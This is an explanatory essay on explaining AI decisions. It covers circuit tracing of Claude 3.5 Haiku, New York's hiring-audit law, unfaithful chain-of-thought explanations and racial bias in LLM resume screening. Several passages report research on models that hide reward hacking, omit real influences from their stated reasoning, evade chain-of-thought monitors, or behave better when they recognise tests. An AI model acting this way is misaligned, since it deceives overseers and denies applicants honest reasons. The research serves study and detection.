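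Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, none of which correspond to carrying a 1. Haiku's explanation is highly plausible because it correctly describes how people add, but it is not faithful. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which Haiku learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text and learned to add by a separate process. They traced a similar mismatch when Haiku appeared to work through a calculation but had derived a middle step from the answer the user suggested.

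Haiku planned over a longer stretch when it wrote a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although Haiku produces one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a planned word at the line break, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder lacked features for the words Haiku had planned.

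Some intermediate steps are judgements that do not appear in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under her right ribs and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the word. After the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis of a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, whose features had also been active. This was a textbook case. In a harder one, about a man short of breath, the researchers could not tell whether Haiku was weighing the two likely diagnoses against each other.

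They also examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training, and to keep quiet about it. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with the model, but in only one of the same prompts without that formatting. One of the flaws was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Turning down the related features cut the probability that the model would add such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Tracing could therefore help find goals that a model does not reveal when asked, though here the researchers knew what they were looking for.

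### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

A successful graph captures only part of the model's computation, and the measured share depends on the score used. In one sample graph, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through features without passing through an error term. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partial explanations, was 80%. Pruning and grouping then remove more of the computation from the graph. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the research that even on short, simple prompts the method captures "a fraction of the total computation". The method can fail completely on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing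 software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

#### How attention forms

The method takes attention patterns from the original model and does not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before.

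The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this to a feature on the text just after the letter B, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Working by hand, the researchers then found three features that mark correct options, but could only guess at the rest. They found many cases in which this omission made a graph "essentially useless". Language models are often used to choose among items in a text, so the omission also affects ordinary uses.

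#### Features that stay silent

Graphs show only active features, but an inactive one can be the reason for an answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of him. A group of features that favour declining to answer is active by default in conversations. When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for well-known people suppress that group, and Haiku answers "basketball". Explaining this answer requires noticing that the declining features were switched off, which the researchers discovered by comparing the two prompts.

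This default can also fail. Haiku wrongly credited a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the features that make it decline to answer, even though it could not name one of his papers. When the researchers turned the familiarity features down far enough, Haiku declined.

#### One token at a time

Each graph accounts for a single output token. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, not counting testing. At that rate, tracing every token of a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the method would need further development to cover the thousands of words of reasoning that modern models produce.

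The tests are coarse. Researchers usually try changing a whole group of features at several layers, choose the layer with the largest effect, and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the corrected copy with the original more systematically, the two responded similarly to changes one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. If the method found nothing wrong with a model, Lindsey and colleagues would consider this only modest evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that it had missed a problem.

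### Open tools, larger models and agents

Anyone can now try the method on some models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this, along with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. According to *circuit-tracer*, the library's page on the Python software site PyPI, users can build a graph, annotate it in a browser and set features to any value to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia has also published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit group EleutherAI. Outsiders still cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights.

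The computation needed to train transcoders is another obstacle, especially for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder for a Google model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip. For a version with 9 billion parameters, using a transcoder with more features and more training data, they estimated 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long. A larger transcoder captures more of the model's computation, but its features also become more specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

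Labelling Haiku's 30 million features by hand, at a minute each, would take one person 57 years without a break, so researchers are trying to automate the work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability and its uses for safety, also describes methods that put a model's internal activity into words. In one, LatentQA, researchers train a language model to do this. Such a description is easier to read than a graph, but a language model wrote it, so it needs checking, as Haiku's account of its arithmetic shows. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

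Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand from the start, for example by limiting how many weights they use. This is closer to Rudin's advice to lenders, but applied to much larger models.

Language models increasingly act as agents that carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a car on a dealer's website. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied one way agents fail. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, carry out tasks on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. A typical mistake was typing into a search box that did not exist.

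The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to predict these mistakes from the model's state just before it began to write. Given one valid and one invented action, the probe would rate the invented one as more likely to be a mistake about 80% of the time. Pushing the model's internal state along a direction taken from a probe corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

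Explaining the mistakes was much harder. The researchers adjusted sets of attention units and neuron layers that seemed responsible, and the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. The list of available actions clearly influenced the model's choice, but they could not identify what in the list caused the mistakes. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. They also could not compare a good run with a bad one as easily as they had compared Dallas and Oakland, because a different action leads to a different page and the two runs soon have little in common.

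The study covered a small model and one kind of mistake, so other agents may be easier to explain. But Aghzal and colleagues argue that the difficulty is general, since most successes in the field come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while an agent's input changes with every step it takes. Even their successful correction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt presented the actions. A probe can serve as a warning even when nobody knows exactly what sets it off, but its users would have to retest it whenever someone rewrote the prompt.

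## Hiring with language models: required notices and the reasons models give

An employer that screens thousands of applicants with a language model will not spend hours tracing how the model judged each one. Publishing some facts about the tool, or having the model write a few sentences of reasons with every decision, takes much less work. New York City has required employers to publish such facts since 2023, and any chatbot will give reasons on request.

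### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. At least 10 business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

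According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how it scores them. Suppose a program passes 80 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 40% and 25%, so the women's impact ratio is 25/40, or 0.625. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. This employer could publish its 0.625 and keep using the program, as long as it did not break other anti-discrimination laws.

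Unlike Article 86 of the EU AI Act, Local Law 144 gives a rejected applicant no right to learn why the tool marked her down. She may read in a notice on the employer's website that a program assesses "relevant experience", but the notice need not mention the job she applied for. Because the law imposes a duty to disclose, the fair way to judge it is by whether the facts reach the public.

### Few notices and few audits

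For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They looked for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers and on the employers' profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers verified what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether there were any others. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

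These numbers are very low, but they do not prove that the other employers broke the law. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would not apply to a recruiter who gave equal weight to a score of 41 and a two-year gap in a CV. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and two that use the same program differently could correctly reach opposite answers. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs.

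An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the rules, or is breaking the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

The published audits look favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. A lawyer might well advise withholding such a report, since a published ratio of 0.625 could help someone sue for discrimination, while a missing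 report risks a fine of 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day if someone notices.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit made public under the law and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. None of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

### What the enforcers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had checked the published material of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had received only two complaints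 about such tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

The difference between one problem and 17 is more worrying than the low number of complaints, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, while DCWP had the documents. So even some employers that had tried to comply made defective disclosures, and DCWP, which was supposed to check them, did not notice. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

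Local Law 144 is still in force. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites complaints about missing audits and notices. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions, and it advises companies to list their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

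National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. A low impact ratio in an audit is now more useful to a rejected applicant, which gives employers another reason not to publish it.

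Other states have not adopted the audit requirement. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes new laws in Illinois and Connecticut that require employers to give notice but not to commission bias audits.

### Reasons as a further output

A recruiter can paste a CV into a language model, ask whether to interview the applicant and get the answer "No". If he asks why, the model will give a fluent answer, perhaps that the applicant has never managed a warehouse. The model keeps no log of how it decided, so it generates this reason the same way it generated the "No", by working out a probable continuation of the text so far. That text now consists of the CV, the question, the "No" and the request for reasons.

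If the recruiter edits the conversation to change the model's answer to "Yes" and then asks why, the model will probably praise the same applicant, although it never decided in her favour. He could also ask the original question twice and get two different sets of reasons for the same refusal.

The reasons could still be accurate. While writing them, the model can draw on what it computed when it read the CV. But nothing guarantees that the reasons match that computation, as researchers showed when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

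Asking for the reasons before the decision helps somewhat. Text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. Because each new word depends on the words before it, the reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer can also depend directly on the CV, including the name at the top, and the chain of thought may not mention these other influences.

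### Hiring simulations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told language models to act as screening agents and decide whether to interview candidates. Most of the evidence comes from real CVs of IT workers, on which the researchers changed the names to suggest a Black or a white candidate, or a man or a woman. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (three of Google's Gemma models and one from Mistral).

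Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

When the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no, the three commercial models chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. The Mistral model's gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap across the main experiments was 12 points, and it reached 15 for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity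 that came from Meta's page.

Changes to the prompt affected the results in ways an employer could not easily have predicted. When the commercial models had to write their reasoning before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

These were simulations covering two racial groups and two genders, and most lacked the job description that a real screening prompt would normally include. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size in the models employers use now. The finding most likely to last is that a tool can pass a simple bias test and fail once someone adds a paragraph about the company.

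#### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in the settings where the models' decisions were biased. They looked for keywords by hand and also had GPT-4o review the texts. Neither search found an explanation that mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

The researchers then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write longer reasoning. In one setting it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the researchers changed the demographic signal. The reasoning never acknowledged this, and a recruiter reading it would have found neutral-sounding grounds for both decisions.

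#### Editing the model's internal representations

The researchers also tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models. At each layer, they averaged the model's internal activity over texts about one group and over texts about the other. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, which roughly encodes race or gender. They calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and then changed the activity v at every token:

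v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

The product v·u measures how far the activity lies along the direction. If the average were 3 for one group and −1 for the other, the midpoint would be 1, and the edit would set every candidate's value to 1 and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. The name would still be in the model's input, but the candidate's activity would no longer be closer to one group's average than the other's along that direction.

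The gaps fell to under 1 point in most settings and stayed below 2.5 in all of them. The edit also worked when a CV's only racial signal was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

Altering the open models' internal representation of race and gender nearly closed the gaps, which is good evidence that the gaps depended on that representation. This doesn't directly explain the commercial models' behavior, because the researchers searched those models' written reasons but did not edit their internal activity. An employer that rents a model over the internet could not make the edit either.

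### From a group to one applicant

The gaps are averages, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Suppose a model screens 100 CVs twice, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one. It accepts 60 under both names and rejects 25 under both. Another 12 pass only with the Black-sounding name, and 3 pass only with the white-sounding name. The acceptance rate is 63% with white-sounding names and 72% with Black-sounding names, a gap of 9 points.

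Of the 37 white applicants whom the model rejected, 12 would have got an interview under the other name. The gap gives a rejected white applicant grounds for suspicion, but he is more likely to be among the 25 whom the model would have rejected anyway. The model's written reasons would not help him find out which group he is in, since they would not mention race in either case.

Someone with access to the tool could rerun his own CV under a different name. A changed decision would be strong but not conclusive evidence of racial bias, because the decision on a borderline CV can flip after a change unrelated to race. A careful tester would therefore repeat the run many times and try other names from the same group. If the decision stayed the same, his college or address might still have signalled his race. The test would also have to use the employer's exact prompt, because Karvonen and Marks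 found that the surrounding details could create or remove the bias.

An audit under Local Law 144 compares groups, which is a better way to look for bias than reading the written reasons, but it could still miss this case. The impact ratio is 63 divided by 72, or 0.875, above the customary threshold of 0.8. DCWP also lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If one company's prompt causes a bias that the others' prompts do not, pooling will dilute that bias.

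### How often models admit to an influence

Researchers have compared models' written reasoning with what influenced their answers in many settings, including résumé screening. Much of this work goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples. When the correct option in every example was (A), the models tended to choose (A) and wrote arguments for it. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, such nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the nudged answers, and only one mentioned the nudge.

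Reasoning models are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but they still don't do so reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers Chen, Benton and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and R1 in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

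In a second experiment, researchers trained models in settings with a planted flaw that let a model earn a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Planted hints might exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions instead. A model that answers "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X has contradicted itself, though it may give a plausible argument each time. The researchers found systematic contradictions of this kind in about 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

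That tiny figure is compatible with Claude's 25% in the hint experiment. The paired questions measure how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use, while the hints measure how often its stated reasons include an influence known to have changed its answer. A screening model could hardly ever contradict itself and still never give a candidate's name as a reason, even when the name changed its decision.

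*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), citing earlier work, notes that these tests all check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not examine its internal computation. They can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing them does not prove it faithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found the reasoning models write before answering may be more faithful than the answers they present. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this divergence. An employer that saves only the model's final paragraph may therefore be keeping the less faithful part.

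### When a model has to write out its working

Some researchers think this evidence makes written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything about it, because there is nothing to work out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated this type of experiment with influences that a model could act on only after several steps of calculation. The models then had to write out those steps, where a reader could see them, and needed considerable help to hide them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

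Earlier experiments support this. Lanham and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, cut models' chains of thought short and inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. Writing out its reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on some sets of school science questions.

The reply is convincing for tasks such as planning a cyberattack or doing a long calculation, and for anyone monitoring a model for signs of them. But a capable model can assess a CV in one reading and can favour a name without writing out any steps. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is why their models' explanations left out race and gender. Most decisions that an applicant would want explained are similarly easy for a model.

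Researchers now often separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning could detect a particular behaviour. *Lie to Me* reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors, and that monitorability differs sharply between families of models. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that reasoning had become less monitorable in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

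## Whether a rejected applicant could use these explanations

Written reasoning that is accurate most of the time can be useful to a developer monitoring thousands of outputs, but a rejected applicant needs an accurate account of the decision in their own case.

Suppose Lena Brandt applies to a furniture retailer in Lyon for a job as purchasing manager. The retailer rents a frontier model over the internet. Its software sends the model each CV with the job description and asks for some reasoning, followed by a score out of 100. The software passes the 20 highest-scoring of the 240 applicants to a recruiter and rejects the rest. The lowest score among the 20 is 70, and Brandt gets 61. Nobody at the retailer reads her CV, so the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation.

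### Five tests

The laws and judgments on automated decisions suggest five questions to ask about any explanation she receives:

- Does it describe the procedure the retailer actually applied to her data, as the Court of Justice required in CK's case?
- Can she understand it?
- Can she use it to contest the decision?
- Can a court verify it?
- Can the employer obtain it?

The fourth, verifiability, has the weakest legal basis, because the Advocate General called for it but the Court left it out of its answer. Yet if no court can check an explanation, a dishonest employer has little reason to tell the truth.

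The retailer could consider four kinds of explanation. It could forward the model's written reason, which is that Brandt has "limited experience of negotiating with suppliers". It could compute an input attribution that divides her score among the sections of her CV. It could ask for a circuit trace like those Anthropic's researchers made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Or it could alter her CV, rerun the model and report how the score changed.

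| Test | Written reason | Input attribution | Circuit trace | Reruns with altered CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the procedure applied | Not reliably | In part | In part, for one token at a time | In part: what mattered, not how |
| She can understand it | Yes | Mostly | No, without an expert | Yes |
| She can contest the decision with it | Only if it is true | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| A court can verify it | Not by reading it | The arithmetic, but not the choice of comparison | Not yet | Yes, while the same model is available |
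| The employer can obtain it | Yes | A rough version | Not for a rented model | Yes |

Brandt would understand the written reason at once and could reply that she negotiated with suppliers for six years. But models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their output, so she might win that argument without addressing the real cause of her score.

To produce the attribution, the software would delete sections of her CV in different combinations and compare the results with a CV that scores 70. It might assign seven of her nine missing points to her employment dates and two to her qualifications. She would learn that the dates counted against her, but not whether the problem was a gap, a short stay in her last job or her age, which the dates reveal. The numbers would depend on the comparison CV and what the software put in place of the deleted sections.

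The reruns are more useful. Suppose the retailer submits each version of her CV 20 times because the model's scores vary slightly. The unchanged CV averages 61. Describing her work with suppliers more fully raises the average to 62, and using a man's name leaves it at 61. When the retailer fills a 14-month gap, during which she looked after her father, the average rises to 73. She then knows that the gap kept her out of the top 20 and that the reason the model gave made almost no difference. She can ask a person to reconsider, and argue that caring for a parent has no bearing on her ability to work as a furniture buyer.

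Reruns don't show how the model used the gap, and the retailer could report only the alterations that reflect well on it. A court's expert could test other alterations, but only if the provider still offers the same model, which it may not if the case goes on for years, as CK's did. If the retailer had put many CVs into one prompt and asked for a ranking, the expert would also need the other applicants' CVs.

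### Several explanations for one behaviour

Circuit traces should do best on the first test, because they are the only one of the four kinds of explanation that looks inside the model. But more than one trace may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own standards for a good explanation lead to a single answer.

They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of it that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 valid readings as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

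Two of the possible algorithms show how explanations can differ. A network could check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and output 1 only if the first check is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Both algorithms give the right output for every input.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with a proposed algorithm and searching for where the network carries it out. They changed the network's internal states and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This is a stricter test, but both algorithms they tried passed it perfectly, and they found 159 ways to match the two algorithms to the network.

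As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer readings, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the readings to one either.

One trace of Brandt's score might pass through a feature that represents her age, while another that fits equally well might not. Her lawyer would present the first in court and the retailer the second, and the usual tests would not settle which was right.

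These networks are very small, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large language models, though they think anyone who expects it to vanish should show why. They also describe a pragmatic view, under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. That view resolves much of the concern in Brandt's case, because the range of scores the model gives when someone fills her career gap is the same however many explanations there are of how it used the gap. She needs to know the true mechanism only where the law depends on an intermediate step, such as whether the model inferred her age and lowered her score because of it.

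### What else a trace would need

Even a trace with no competing explanations would be hard to produce. Before giving the score of 61, the model might have written 600 tokens of reasoning. A graph for the score alone would probably show that the score drew on that reasoning, but not why the model wrote it. Tracing every token would take a trained person hundreds of hours for this applicant alone, and the retailer rejected 219 others. Orgad and colleagues note that many mechanistic studies of language models cover only the prediction of a single next token, whereas ordinary use involves many. The graphs also omit much of the computation, including how the model picks out the passages it attends to, which would be central to explaining how it read a CV.

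The retailer could not make a trace because it has no access to the model's weights. The provider has access, but the AI Act does not clearly oblige it to analyse a single output for a customer. A retailer that ran an open model on its own computers would have the weights, but it would still need a trained transcoder and someone who could interpret the results.

A court would also not know how to check a trace. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way of auditing its experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them directly because their methods differed. Seemingly small choices can change the result. For example, researchers often find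 the important parts of a model by comparing its activity on two prompts, and changing the second prompt or the way they measure the effect can change which parts seem to matter most.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to publish replications, failures and criticisms on a shared platform, and to develop guidelines from them. One guideline would be to run the method on a random model and check that it no longer finds a convincing explanation. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is correct. The platform and guidelines would help a court's expert, who would now have to judge each trace from personal experience.

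### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A trace also depends on the quality of its features. The transcoder used for Haiku is closely related to the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Researchers had hoped these features would match the concepts the model uses.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training). The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different data sets and included new jailbreaks.

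A simple linear probe on the model's activity was almost perfect on the new kinds of request. A detector based on one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features fitted those examples well but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse than one on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

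Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or has one that the autoencoder missed. They reduced their work on sparse autoencoders and doubted that related techniques, including transcoders, would transform the field soon. The autoencoder's features had still helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as formatting.

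Other work supports their doubts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods, even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The method may work better on a real model than on artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. A trace of Brandt's score with no feature for age would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not used her age.

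In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because the approximation error in these methods showed no sign of going away and partly because most existing techniques struggle with long reasoning and agents. It now recommends starting with the simplest method that might work and judging it by how well it does on a measurable task. One task it suggests is finding the smallest change to a prompt that predictably changes the model's behaviour, which is close to what the retailer does when it reruns Brandt's CV.

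According to the same document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, because it had become better at recognising tests. After researchers weakened that recognition by editing the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Likewise, a model rerun on an altered CV might score it differently from a real one if it noticed something artificial, so an examiner should make the alterations look ordinary.

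### The aim for 2027

Some researchers and executives expect interpretability to do much better than this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's goal that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". He compared the technology he had in mind to an MRI scan and said he would bet strongly on its arriving within five to ten years. His optimism had some basis, since in one exercise a team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams identified it, some using interpretability tools. He also had cases like Brandt's in mind, since he gave mortgage assessments as an example of a use that the law blocks because nobody can explain the models.

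Progress towards that goal has been mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (updated October 2026) reports that interpretability has become an important part of how the company checks its models' behaviour, and that all its recent system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) include evidence from it. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had turned from its long-term project of fully understanding models to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

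The routine use of interpretability in safety checks is a real achievement, but it is still some way short of reliably detecting most problems, and the target date for that goal is now very close. The blog post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability should be one of several safeguards, rather than the one dependable way to find deception. Its author later added that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only way.

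Meeting the goal would also help Brandt less than Amodei's mortgage example suggests. The scan he describes would look for problems in a model such as tendencies to lie or seek power, or vulnerability to jailbreaks. It might reveal that the model penalises older applicants in general, but Brandt would still have to find out whether it had penalised her for her age.

### Regulators as the users

Brandt may not be the right person to receive a circuit trace. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability should supply evidence for auditors, certification bodies, insurers and regulators. They want developers to build models from separable parts and keep permanent records of which parts contributed to a decision. A regulator could then confirm, for instance, that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law.

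The argument has considerable merit. A regulator can hire people who know how to read attribution graphs, and the cost of one investigation is spread across everyone the model scores. The provider could also show the regulator the model's weights without publishing them. Orgad and colleagues similarly distinguish policymakers, who rely on summaries of a whole system, from experts such as doctors, who need to justify a particular diagnosis.

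But the tools, training and institutions for such audits do not exist at scale, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which an audit produces a compelling account that would not survive scrutiny and gives everyone false confidence. A regulator who suspected age discrimination could learn more today by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. Amodei himself thought it too early to require companies to scan their models, because it was unclear what a law should make them do. He preferred to have them disclose how they use interpretability in testing.

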